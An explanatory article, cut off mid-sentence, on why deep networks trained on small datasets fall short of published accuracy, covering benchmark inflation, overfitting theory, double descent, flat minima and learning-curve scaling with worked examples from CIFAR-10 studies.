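# Why deep networks underperform their reported accuracy on small datasets

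## What the shortfall is and what it is made of

Deep neural networks are computer models that learn a task from examples, such as photographs labeled with the object they show. Researchers publish a network's accuracy, the share of new examples it classifies correctly, and others use these figures to choose methods. Someone who trains the same network on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of their own often gets a much lower accuracy. The shortfall is the reported accuracy minus the accuracy they measure.

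The shortfall can be very large. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) introduced WRN-16-8, an image classifier with 16 layers and 11 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images of ten kinds of object, and it classified 95.7% of the other 10,000 correctly (the median of five runs). The paper also gives 95.2%, from a different way of preparing the images. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained the same design on 500 images, 50 of each kind. They reached 58.2% after a careful search for good training settings, and put the figure for common default settings at about 46%. Guessing would score 10%. The shortfall is 37.5 points with the tuned settings and about 50 with the defaults.

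### Training and scoring a network

A network is a long formula. It takes in the pixel values of an image and gives out a probability for each class, and what it gives out depends on its parameters, the 11 million numbers in WRN-16-8, which start out random. Training changes the parameters so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy. For $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, it is

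$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $w$ stands for all the parameters together and $p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is zero if every correct label gets probability 1, and it grows without limit as those probabilities approach zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Each step moves every parameter the opposite way:

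$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Training can fail if the steps are so large that they overshoot, and it is slow if they are too small. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step would also be slow, so each step uses a small random batch of them. The batch gives the right gradient on average, and the variance of its noise falls as $1/b$ for a batch of $b$ examples, according to *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used batches of 128 images, so one pass through the training images, called an epoch, took about 390 steps. They ran 200 epochs.

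The learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs are hyperparameters, settings that someone fixes before training starts rather than values that gradient descent adjusts. Another is weight decay, which discourages extreme parameter values by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters. People usually try several configurations and keep the best, so they need some examples on which to compare them.

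Accuracy on the training examples is a poor measure of a network's performance, because a network can do well on them by memorising them. Researchers therefore hold back two further groups of examples, a validation set for comparing configurations and a test set used only to score the final choice. One set cannot properly serve both purposes, because the configuration that scores best on a validation set does so partly by happening to suit those particular examples, and its score tends to be too high. A test set that played no part in any choice does not have this bias. Its score can still be too high or too low because the sample is limited, but these errors average out to zero, as the University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain.

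Brigato and colleagues followed this scheme. They trained on roughly 300 of their 500 images and used the other 200 or so to compare 250 configurations. Then they retrained the network on all 500 with the best configuration and tested it on 10,000 images they had not used in the search. If they had compared the configurations on those 10,000 images instead, no one could have told from the final score. *Generalization*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that we can use test data to detect a model that fits its training examples too closely, but we have no further set to detect a model that someone has fitted to the test data.

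Giving up 200 of 500 examples is a large loss of data, and k-fold cross-validation avoids it. With $k = 5$, the user randomly divides the 500 examples into five parts of 100, trains a network on four parts and scores it on the fifth. The user repeats this until each part has been used for scoring, then averages the five scores. This uses every example once for scoring and four times for training. It requires five rounds of training instead of one, and the average tends to slightly underestimate the accuracy of a network trained on all 500 examples, because each network was trained on only 400. When the user compares many configurations by cross-validation, the winner's average is a validation score and is biased upward as before. Nested cross-validation removes this bias by repeating every choice inside each training portion.

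### The generalisation gap is something else

Textbooks on this subject usually begin with the generalisation gap, and it is easy to confuse with the shortfall. For a trained model $f$, it is the accuracy on the training examples minus the accuracy on new examples from the same source:

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr[f(x) = y].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts correct answers. Test accuracy estimates the probability on the right, which is over new pairs $(x, y)$. Overfitting, or fitting accidental features of the training examples that do not hold for new ones, widens the gap.

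The gap between training and test accuracy describes a single model, while the shortfall usually compares two, the published one and the user's. Suppose WRN-16-8 classified all its training images correctly, whether it was trained on 50,000 images or 500. Its gap would be 4.3 points in the first case and 41.8 in the second, and the shortfall would be the difference, 37.5 points. If the network trained on 500 images instead scored 58.2% on those images, the same as its test accuracy, its gap would be zero but the shortfall would still be 37.5 points. That model would be underfitting and might benefit from longer training, which is poor advice for many models that overfit. A wide gap is therefore a clue to what went wrong with the user's model, but it doesn't show whether the published figure was right.

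### Inflation, real loss and measurement error

To separate a wrong report from a worse model, four numbers are enough:

- $R$, the reported score;
- $B$, the true accuracy of the reported model on its own kind of data;
- $S$, the true accuracy of the same method after training on the small dataset, on the kind of data its user needs it for;
- $M$, the score that the user measures.

"True accuracy" here means accuracy over an unlimited supply of new examples. Nobody can observe it directly. The shortfall then splits as

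$$R - M = \underbrace{(R - B)}_{\text{inflation}} + \underbrace{(B - S)}_{\text{real loss}} + \underbrace{(S - M)}_{\text{measurement error}}.$$

The equation holds whatever the four values are, since $B$ and $S$ cancel on the right. Its use is in sorting the causes.

Inflation is the amount by which the reported accuracy overstates the accuracy of the model it describes. Researchers cause it when they tune hyperparameters on the test set, report the validation score of the best model from a search, or include the test examples when selecting input features. More generally, it comes from leakage, which occurs whenever information about the test examples influences how the model is built. Luck on a small test set can also add a few points, and selective publication turns that luck into a bias because lucky results are published more often than unlucky ones.

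Real loss covers everything that makes the user's model worse than the reported one, such as having fewer examples, keeping training settings that suit a large dataset, or working with harder or less familiar data. Measurement error comes mostly from the size of the user's own test set. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on 100 examples will typically be off by about four points in either direction. Any of the three terms can be negative. For instance, a user who tunes on their own test set pushes $M$ above $S$, which hides part of the shortfall.

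In an invented example, a paper reports 92% accuracy and a user measures 73%, so the shortfall is 19 points. If the true accuracy is 87% for the paper's model and 76% for the user's, inflation is 5 points (92 − 87), real loss is 11 (87 − 76) and measurement error is 3 (76 − 73). Most of the shortfall is then real loss, and more data or better settings could recover a good part of it. If the paper's model has a true accuracy of only 78%, the user sees the same 92% and 73%, but inflation is 14 points and real loss only 2. The user could then spend months tuning the model to reach 92%, an accuracy the paper's model never had.

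Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a similar split in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and scored existing models on them. They divided the drop in accuracy into an "adaptivity gap" from repeated tuning on the old test set, a "distribution gap" from differences between the old and new images, and random sampling error, which they call the "generalization gap" (not the sense used above). They changed only the test set, whereas here the user also trains the model afresh, so $B - S$ has to cover more than their distribution gap does.

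CIFAR-10 is a famous benchmark, a public dataset on whose fixed test set researchers compete. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images. The later, higher-scoring models lost the least. They should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the reported scores, because more tuning went into them. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning is an unlikely explanation.

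In the Wide ResNet case, tuning on the test set, leakage and measurement error together explain perhaps two of the 37.5 points. The rest is real loss, and a user who keeps the default settings loses some 12 points more. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found that picking the best of 30 configurations by test score raised the accuracy of eight CIFAR-10 networks by between 0.08 and 0.18 points over choosing without the test scores. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found that about 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images have near-duplicates among the training images. When they replaced those test images, the error of six networks rose by 0.41 points on average. Brigato and colleagues tested on this cleaned set, which otherwise consists of the original images, so the harder photographs of Recht and colleagues do not affect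 the comparison. Measurement error is also small, since a test on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point.

### A benchmark's score and a small study's score

All this assumed that the reported score came from a large benchmark. Often it comes from another small study, which changes how much each term contributes. For example, a paper might report 90% accuracy using data from 150 patients, and a reader who repeats the method with 150 similar patients might get 75%. Scarce data cannot explain the difference, because both had the same amount. Unless the patients differ or the reader trained the model badly, the real loss is close to zero, and the 15 points must come from inflation and measurement error.

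Inflation can also be larger in a small study, because scores on a small test set fluctuate more and the best of many attempts exceeds the true accuracy by more. Fregonara and colleagues repeated their experiment on RTE, a language task with 2,767 examples in all, and found that tuning on the test set added between 1.26 and 2.81 points, about fifteen times as much as on CIFAR-10. The RTE networks had also already learned from other text, so the two experiments differed in more than size, but a larger gain is what one would expect with a smaller dataset.

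The shortfall can be much larger with a couple of hundred examples. *EasyClassifier* (2026), which presents classification software for researchers who do not program, tests how accurate the usual scores are for seven standard classifiers, none of them deep networks. It ran them on one half of each dataset and treated the chosen model's performance on the untouched half as the true performance. It examined the common practice of preparing the data with all rows included and then reporting the best classifier's cross-validation score. On a medical dataset of 183 rows, this practice overstated performance by 9.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the software's own final score. Either figure could be off by several points, because half of 183 rows is a small test set. Across the datasets, most of the overstatement came from reporting the best classifier's own score, and little came from preparing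 the data with all rows included.

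## How a network fits a small dataset without learning the rule

In the Wide ResNet example, nearly all of the shortfall was a real loss of accuracy. Networks rarely lose accuracy because they cannot fit a small dataset. A network with 11 million parameters can usually classify all 500 training images correctly, but it can do so in a vast number of ways that lead to different predictions on new images.

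### Many functions fit the same examples

Even a model with two parameters can fit its training data without learning the rule. Suppose it predicts a number from two inputs as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the true rule is $y = 2x_1$, so the second input is irrelevant. The only training example has inputs $(1, 1)$ and answer 2. Every pair of parameters that adds up to 2 fits it exactly, including the true rule $(2, 0)$, but also $(0, 2)$ and $(-5, 7)$. The squared loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and its gradient has two equal components, so gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ raises both parameters equally and converges to $(1, 1)$. The training loss is then zero, but the model predicts 1 for the new inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose correct answers are 2 and 0.

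Larger linear models behave the same way. Each example supplies one equation, and $n$ equations cannot determine $p$ parameters when $p > n$, so infinitely many settings fit the data, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out. The gradient for one example is a multiple of that example's inputs, so gradient descent starting from zero can only add up multiples of the training inputs. The parameters therefore stay at zero in any direction that the training examples do not cover. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains that this produces the minimum-norm fit, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. In the example above, that sum is 2 for the fit and 4 for the true rule. Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm fit whether or not the true rule has small parameters.

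Nobody has such an exact description of where gradient descent ends up for deep networks, but the parameter-counting argument still applies. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can reproduce any labels on $n$ different examples with $d$ input values each. Their construction uses $d$ parameters to reduce each example to a single number. It then places $n$ thresholds along the number line, one just below each example, and gives each threshold an output weight that affects only the examples above it. Setting the weights one at a time, from the lowest threshold to the highest, gives every example its assigned label. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 input values each, this takes 4,072 parameters, and WRN-16-8 has about 2,700 times as many.

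*An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (Zhouluo, 2026) gives a toy example of a bad fit. Zhouluo sampled a wavy curve on the interval from 0 to 1, added noise, and used gradient descent to fit polynomials of degree up to 100. With 150 samples, the degree-100 polynomial had a mean squared error of 0.095 on noise-free test points. With 50 samples, its error was 20.64, whereas a flat line at zero would have had an error of about 0.56. The polynomial fit its 50 samples well but swung widely near the right-hand end of the interval, probably because there were too few samples there to constrain it.

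### The random-label experiment

Until about 2016, a common explanation for the good test accuracy of large networks was that their design or regularisation kept them from memorising the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, which left no rule to learn. They trained several networks on the true labels and on the random ones, with the same hyperparameters. The accuracies below, in percent, are for training without augmentation or weight decay, which together added about three points to Inception's test accuracy.

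| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

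Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on more than a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 classes, and it reached 95.20% training accuracy. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

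These results mean that 100% training accuracy on a small dataset is no evidence of learning, since a network can reach it on meaningless labels. When trained on the true labels, Inception and the three-layer fully connected network fitted all the same images with about the same number of parameters, but their test accuracies differed by 33 points. Many different rules fit the training images, and Inception's convolutional design, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, led it to one that works much better on new images.

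### Why counting parameters gives no useful guarantee

Classical learning theory tries to bound the generalisation gap in advance. A typical bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$ for every function $f$ that the model can represent:

$$\text{true error}(f) \;\le\; \text{training error}(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{\text{capacity} + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant. Capacity measures how flexible the set of functions is. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the functions can label in every possible way, and for networks it grows with the number of parameters. The bound assumes only that training and new examples come independently from the same source, so it must hold for any source, including one with random labels. On random labels, Inception had a training error of zero and a true error of 90%, so the square-root term must be at least 90 percentage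 points. The term does not depend on the labels, so it is just as large for the true labels. The best accuracy the bound can guarantee with true labels is therefore 10%, the same as guessing, while the measured accuracy was about 86%.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a further difficulty caused by noisy labels. If noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on a fraction $q$ of new examples, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least $q$ between its training error and its error on new examples. More data cannot bring the gap below $q$, so no valid upper bound on it can be smaller than $q$. The paper also cautions that guaranteeing a small gap requires a simple set of functions, but a network can generalise well without that guarantee.

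Other bounds depend on the function that training produced. Suppose a list of $N$ functions is fixed before seeing any data. A function with a true error above $\varepsilon$ gets $n$ independent examples all right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the chance that at least one such function on the list does so is at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 95% confidence that a perfect training score means at least 90% true accuracy, $N \cdot 0.9^n$ must be no more than 0.05. With 500 examples, the list must be short enough that 71 bits can identify any function on it. With 50,000 examples, the limit is about 7,600 bits. The parameters of WRN-16-8, stored in the usual 32 bits each, take up about 350 million bits.

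A guarantee of this sort therefore needs a network with a description much shorter than a list of its parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds build on this idea. They replace the list with a probability distribution over parameter values, chosen before training, and their penalty depends on how precisely the parameters must be set to fit the data. A parameter that can vary widely without spoiling the fit adds little to the penalty. Such bounds need not get worse as networks grow, because larger networks can be more compressible than smaller ones with a similar training error, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. The random-label results don't rule out PAC-Bayes bounds or margin bounds, which use the distance of each training example from the point where the network would change its answer.

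These tools are still weak in practice. In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) judge that no bound yet describes the performance of current networks satisfactorily. They tested a classical criterion, which estimates the generalization gap without bounding it, on more than 5,000 networks of 12 designs. The criterion tracked the gap well for networks close to the "neural tangent kernel" regime, where very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training. The correlation disappeared for networks outside that regime.

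### Bias, variance and the peak in the error

Linear regression allows an exact answer to how bad a perfect fit is. Suppose the $p$ inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the answer is $y = \beta \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $s^2$. The signal strength is $r^2 = \|\beta\|^2$. Even someone who knew $\beta$ would have a mean squared error of $s^2$, so the quantity of interest is the excess risk, the error above that level. For a fitted $\hat\beta$ it equals $\|\hat\beta - \beta\|^2$. Its average over training sets splits into two parts:

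$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta - \beta\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\hat\beta - \beta\|^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta - \mathbb{E}\hat\beta\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the fits from many training sets of the same size. Variance measures how widely the individual fits scatter around that average. A user with one small dataset gets only one of these fits.

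Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact risk of the minimum-norm fit. When the model uses all the relevant inputs, the expected excess risk is

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{s^2\,p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } n > p+1, \\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) + \dfrac{s^2\,n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p > n+1, \end{cases}$$

and it is infinite when $n$ is $p-1$, $p$ or $p+1$. The term with $r^2$ is the lost signal. With fewer examples than parameters, the examples cover only $n$ of the $p$ directions, and the fit contains nothing of the part of $\beta$ that lies outside them. The terms with $s^2$ come from fitting the noise.

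The next table uses $p = 100$. Its last three columns assume $r^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.25$, so a model that always predicted zero would have an excess risk of 1.

| Examples | Excess risk in general | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.5\,r^2 + 1.02\,s^2$ | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 90 | $0.1\,r^2 + 10\,s^2$ | 0.01 | 2.59 | 2.60 |
| 110 | $11.1\,s^2$ | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 200 | $1.01\,s^2$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

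Going from 50 examples to 90 more than triples the error, although the model fits its training data perfectly in both cases. With 90 examples, it does far worse than always answering zero. The user would need 135 examples to get a lower error than with 50. The width of the peak in error depends on the noise. With $s^2 = 0.04$, the four excess risk values are 0.54, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.04, which show no peak, but at 95 examples the excess risk is 1.0.

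Nakkiran attributes the peak to how little of a new input lies in directions the existing examples don't cover when $n$ is close to $p$. An input vector with 100 values has a squared length of about 100. If the model already has 50 examples, roughly half of that squared length lies in uncovered directions. If it has 98, only about 2 of the 100 does. To fit the new label exactly, including its noise, the model can adjust only along this short remainder, which takes a very large coefficient. That coefficient distorts the predictions for new inputs. Once there are more examples than parameters, the model can no longer fit all the noise, and the errors increasingly cancel out as more examples are added.

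Networks can show a similar peak. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. As the networks grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak around the size that could just fit the training set, and fell again. This pattern is called double descent. The paper defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. This number depends on the labels and the length of training as well as the network.

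More data moves the peak in test error towards larger networks, so a network that was past the peak can end up on it. In a German-to-English translation task, some Transformers had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. Some convolutional networks did no better on CIFAR-10 with four times as many images. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the strongest peaks with noisy labels, though a few appeared without added noise. Extra data never did harm in their experiments when they stopped training at the best moment.

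It is unclear how often double descent matters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because of how people train them. Part of the effect comes from measuring complexity by the number of parameters. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) uses a measure based on predictions for test inputs, and by that measure bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. A network that can fit 50,000 random labels is far past the peak in test error when it trains on 500 examples, so more data should help it. Double descent is a greater danger for small networks, or when training is so heavily restrained that the network only just fits the examples.

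### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

When some labels are wrong, a network that fits all of them has learned the errors too, but the damage to new predictions varies. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar et al., 2022) classifies interpolating methods, which fit every training label exactly, by how their error on new data changes as the number of training examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, and tempered if it settles somewhat above that. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, for classification, ends up no better than guessing.

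A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example, shows how the tempered case arises. Suppose two classes are cleanly separated, but 10% of the training labels have been flipped at random. With enough data, the nearest training example almost always belongs to the right class, but its label is wrong one time in ten. The error on correctly labelled new examples therefore stays at 10% however much data is added. A majority vote among many neighbours would remove this error, but it would no longer fit every training label.

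Without label noise, a network has no false labels to fit, so this kind of damage does not arise. With a constant share of wrong labels, some damage usually remains. *Deep lifts* (2026), a theoretical study of networks that fit corrupted labels, derives an error floor proportional to the corrupted share. Mallinar and colleagues also found in experiments that many deep networks used in practice belong to the tempered class, which agrees with the steady rise in test error that Zhang and colleagues saw.

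A wrong label affects fewer other predictions when the data has many dimensions, because the model can fit the label by an adjustment in a direction that hardly matters for other inputs. In few dimensions, the wrong label has close neighbours, and the adjustment changes the predictions for them too. In the regression formula with 50 examples, going from 100 input dimensions to 1,000 reduces the noise term from $1.02\,s^2$ to $0.05\,s^2$, but raises the lost signal from $0.5\,r^2$ to $0.95\,r^2$. Overfitting can be benign only if the signal lies in a few strong directions that the examples cover, and there are many weak directions to absorb the noise. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in networks require far more dimensions than examples, and instead studies data of fixed dimension, which it describes as often more realistic.

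A user can't tell from the fit alone which case applies. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that benign and tempered methods memorise the same amount of noise and differ only in their predictions for new inputs. None of the three labels strictly applies to a single dataset, either. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) describes benign overfitting as "an asymptotic property of a sequence of learning problems". A method whose overfitting is benign in the limit may still do badly with 300 examples.

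### Flat minima and the volume of good solutions

Other researchers look for the difference between good and bad fits in the parameters. The training loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters and its height is the loss. Training ends in a low region, loosely called a minimum. A minimum is flat if the parameters can change a lot before the loss rises, and sharp if small changes raise it. Many researchers have argued that flat minima generalise better, and that gradient descent tends to find them because they take up more of the parameter space.

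In high dimensions, small differences in the width of minima become enormous differences in volume. One of the handwritten-digit networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) has about 235,000 parameters. If one minimum is 1% wider than another in every direction, the wider one has more than $10^{1000}$ times the volume. Under the "volume hypothesis", training is likely to end in the kind of minimum that occupies the most volume.

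To estimate a volume, Fan and colleagues started from a trained network and moved its parameters in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. In each direction $k$ they recorded the distance $r_k$ at which the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. For a network with $P$ parameters, the estimate is

$$V \approx V_{\text{ball}} \cdot \frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500} r_k^{\,P},$$

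where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $P$ dimensions. They then compared networks trained on a small dataset with networks trained on a larger one that contained it, and measured both volumes using the loss on the small dataset alone. Both kinds of network fit the small dataset, so both are minima of its landscape.

On MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the minima from the small dataset consistently had the larger volumes and generalised much worse. The simplest digit network reached 97.7% test accuracy when trained on all 60,000 images and 67.5% when trained on 60 of them (0.1%). For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 75.5% and 23.0%. Parameters that would classify new images well therefore existed in the small dataset's loss landscape, but they occupied so little of it that training did not find them. As the dataset grows, the volume of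 the poor minima shrinks faster than that of the good ones, until a good one is the largest.

The claim about flat minima holds up reasonably well for comparing ways of training on the same data, but it doesn't explain why more data helps. When Fan and colleagues held the dataset fixed and changed the training method, smaller batches led to minima with more volume and higher test accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks flat regions. Aiming for sharp minima would still be a mistake, because most of them seem to generalise badly. Networks trained with extra, wrongly labelled images ended in even sharper minima and generalised badly, and an extra 3% of such images was enough to shrink the volume noticeably.

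The evidence is limited because the networks were small and the method measures only the regions reachable in a straight line from the trained network. A few unusually long distances also dominate the sum. On two artificial tasks, separating the arms of a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, the minima from larger datasets were sometimes larger than those from smaller datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that in these tasks many small minima may together take up more space than a few big ones, but their measurements cannot confirm this.

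### What theory can predict about one small dataset

WRN-16-8 has 11 million parameters. With 500 training images, $1 - n/p$ is 0.99995, so the regression formula predicts that the model will miss almost all of the signal, but the network reached 58.2% accuracy on ten classes. The formula assumes inputs with no structure, where every direction matters equally, whereas photographs are highly structured. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that networks generalise on images because brightness mostly varies smoothly within an object and changes abruptly at its edges, a pattern that current networks suit well. Classical theory allows for any data, including data on which such a network would fail.

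Saying that gradient descent favours "simple" functions explains little about generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model, such as a small norm, with good generalisation. The bias helps when the true rule is simple in that same sense. Whether the rule is simple in that sense for 400 tissue scans or 300 customer records depends on the data, and the proofs described here do not establish it.

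Theory supports some expectations. A large network will probably fit the whole dataset, including the wrong labels. Training to a perfect fit on mislabelled data will usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and the loss grows with the share of wrong labels. If a network can only just fit its examples, small changes in its size, the length of training or the amount of data can have erratic effects, and stopping training earlier is worth trying. But nobody can yet use theory to calculate, from 500 labelled images and a network design, whether the test accuracy will be 40%, 58% or 75%.

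## How accuracy depends on the number of examples and the size of the network

Theory cannot yet predict how accuracy falls as the data shrink, but anyone with a larger dataset can measure it. Training one design on samples of increasing size from the same source, and testing it each time, gives a learning curve. Over a wide range of sizes, the curve is usually close to

$$E(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}.$$

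Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $E(n)$ is the error on new examples. The floor $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because some labels are wrong or some images are ambiguous. The factor $a$ sets the height of the curve above that floor. The exponent $b$ sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying the number of examples by $k$ divides the error above the floor by $k^b$. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, with exponents that theory had not yet explained.

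Suppose that $b = 0.35$ and $c = 0$, and that a network trained on 50,000 images has an error of 4%. With 500 images, the error is $100^{0.35} \approx 5$ times as large, or 20%. Accuracy drops from 96% to 80% even if both figures are measured correctly and reported honestly.

The Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell more steeply. Its error rose from 4.3% with 50,000 images to 41.8% with 500, a factor of 9.7, which gives $b = 0.49$ if $c$ is zero. But the formula has three unknowns, and two results aren't enough to determine them. If 3 points of error would remain with unlimited data, the same results give $b = 0.74$. With 5,000 images, the curve with $c = 0$ predicts an error of 13.4%, and the other predicts 10.1%. The estimate of $b$ also reflects tuning as well as the amount of data. With the default training settings, the error at 500 images was about 54%, which gives $b = 0.55$ if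 $c$ is zero.

### The flat start of the curve

The power law must fail when there are very few examples. In the invented case above, it predicts an error of 90% with seven images, which is no better than guessing, and an error of more than 100% with four. A real error curve starts near the guessing level and stays fairly flat until the network has enough examples to learn something useful.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that includes this flat region:

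$$L = L_{\min} + (L_{\text{guess}} - L_{\min})\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{u}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{v}{T^{\beta}} + w\,\frac{p^{\gamma}}{n^{\delta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss on new examples, and $L_{\min}$ is its lower limit. $L_{\text{guess}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability, which is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten classes. $h$ is the sum of the effects of having too few parameters $p$, training too briefly, and overfitting. $T$ is the number of examples processed in training, including repeats. Overfitting increases with the number of parameters and decreases with the number of examples. The remaining letters are constants fitted to measured runs.

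When overfitting dominates $h$ and $L_{\min}$ is close to zero, the formula gives a local exponent of $\delta/(1+h)$. The loss therefore falls at half its eventual rate when it is half the guessing loss ($h = 1$), and at a tenth of its eventual rate when it is 90% of the guessing loss. A curve of the same shape drawn through the two Wide ResNet error rates predicts an error of 15.5% with 5,000 images, which is higher than either power law predicts.

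Bryant and Liu built the ceiling into their formula, so a good fit alone would not be strong evidence for the ceiling. They tested whether the formula could predict results it had not been fitted to. For CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they fitted the formula to smaller training sets and predicted the loss with 50,000 images. The typical error was about 8%, compared with about 20% for a standard power law without the ceiling or overfitting term. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the standard law did slightly better.

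Alongside the polynomial fits, Zhouluo ran image experiments that show the curve more directly, training seven networks on five amounts of data from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the test errors, in percent, for two networks of the same family, ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) and ResNet-152 (about 58 million).

| Training images | CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10: ResNet-152 | CIFAR-100: ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100: ResNet-152 |
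|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| 10,000 | 26.2 | 28.9 | 65.5 | 69.7 |
| 20,000 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 54.0 | 57.7 |
| 30,000 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 48.8 |
| 50,000 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 40.0 | 42.1 |

On CIFAR-100, 5,000 images is 50 per class. Doubling that number reduced ResNet-18's error by a factor of 1.1, an exponent of 0.13. The exponent was 0.28 for the next doubling and averaged 0.33 over the rest of the curve. A user at the start of such a curve could double the dataset, see little improvement and wrongly conclude that more data will not help. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class for the same dataset size, ResNet-18's error did not fall more slowly at the start, and the exponent over the whole range was 0.40.

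The exponent also depends on the network. On the same CIFAR-10 images, it is 0.28 for AlexNet and 0.10 for a plain fully connected network. These values are rough because Zhouluo ran each experiment once, used no regularisation and reported the best test accuracy reached during training. They still show that an exponent reported for one network cannot be applied to another.

### Experiments in which smaller networks won

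The table also supports the common advice to use a small network when there is little data, but only when comparing networks of similar design. With 5,000 images, ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-152 by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-152 was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 by 30,000 images, but it never overtook ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The fully connected network was the smallest of the seven, yet it had the highest error on both datasets at every training set size.

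Bryant and Liu's formula turns the advice into a calculation. With unlimited training time, $h$ is smallest at

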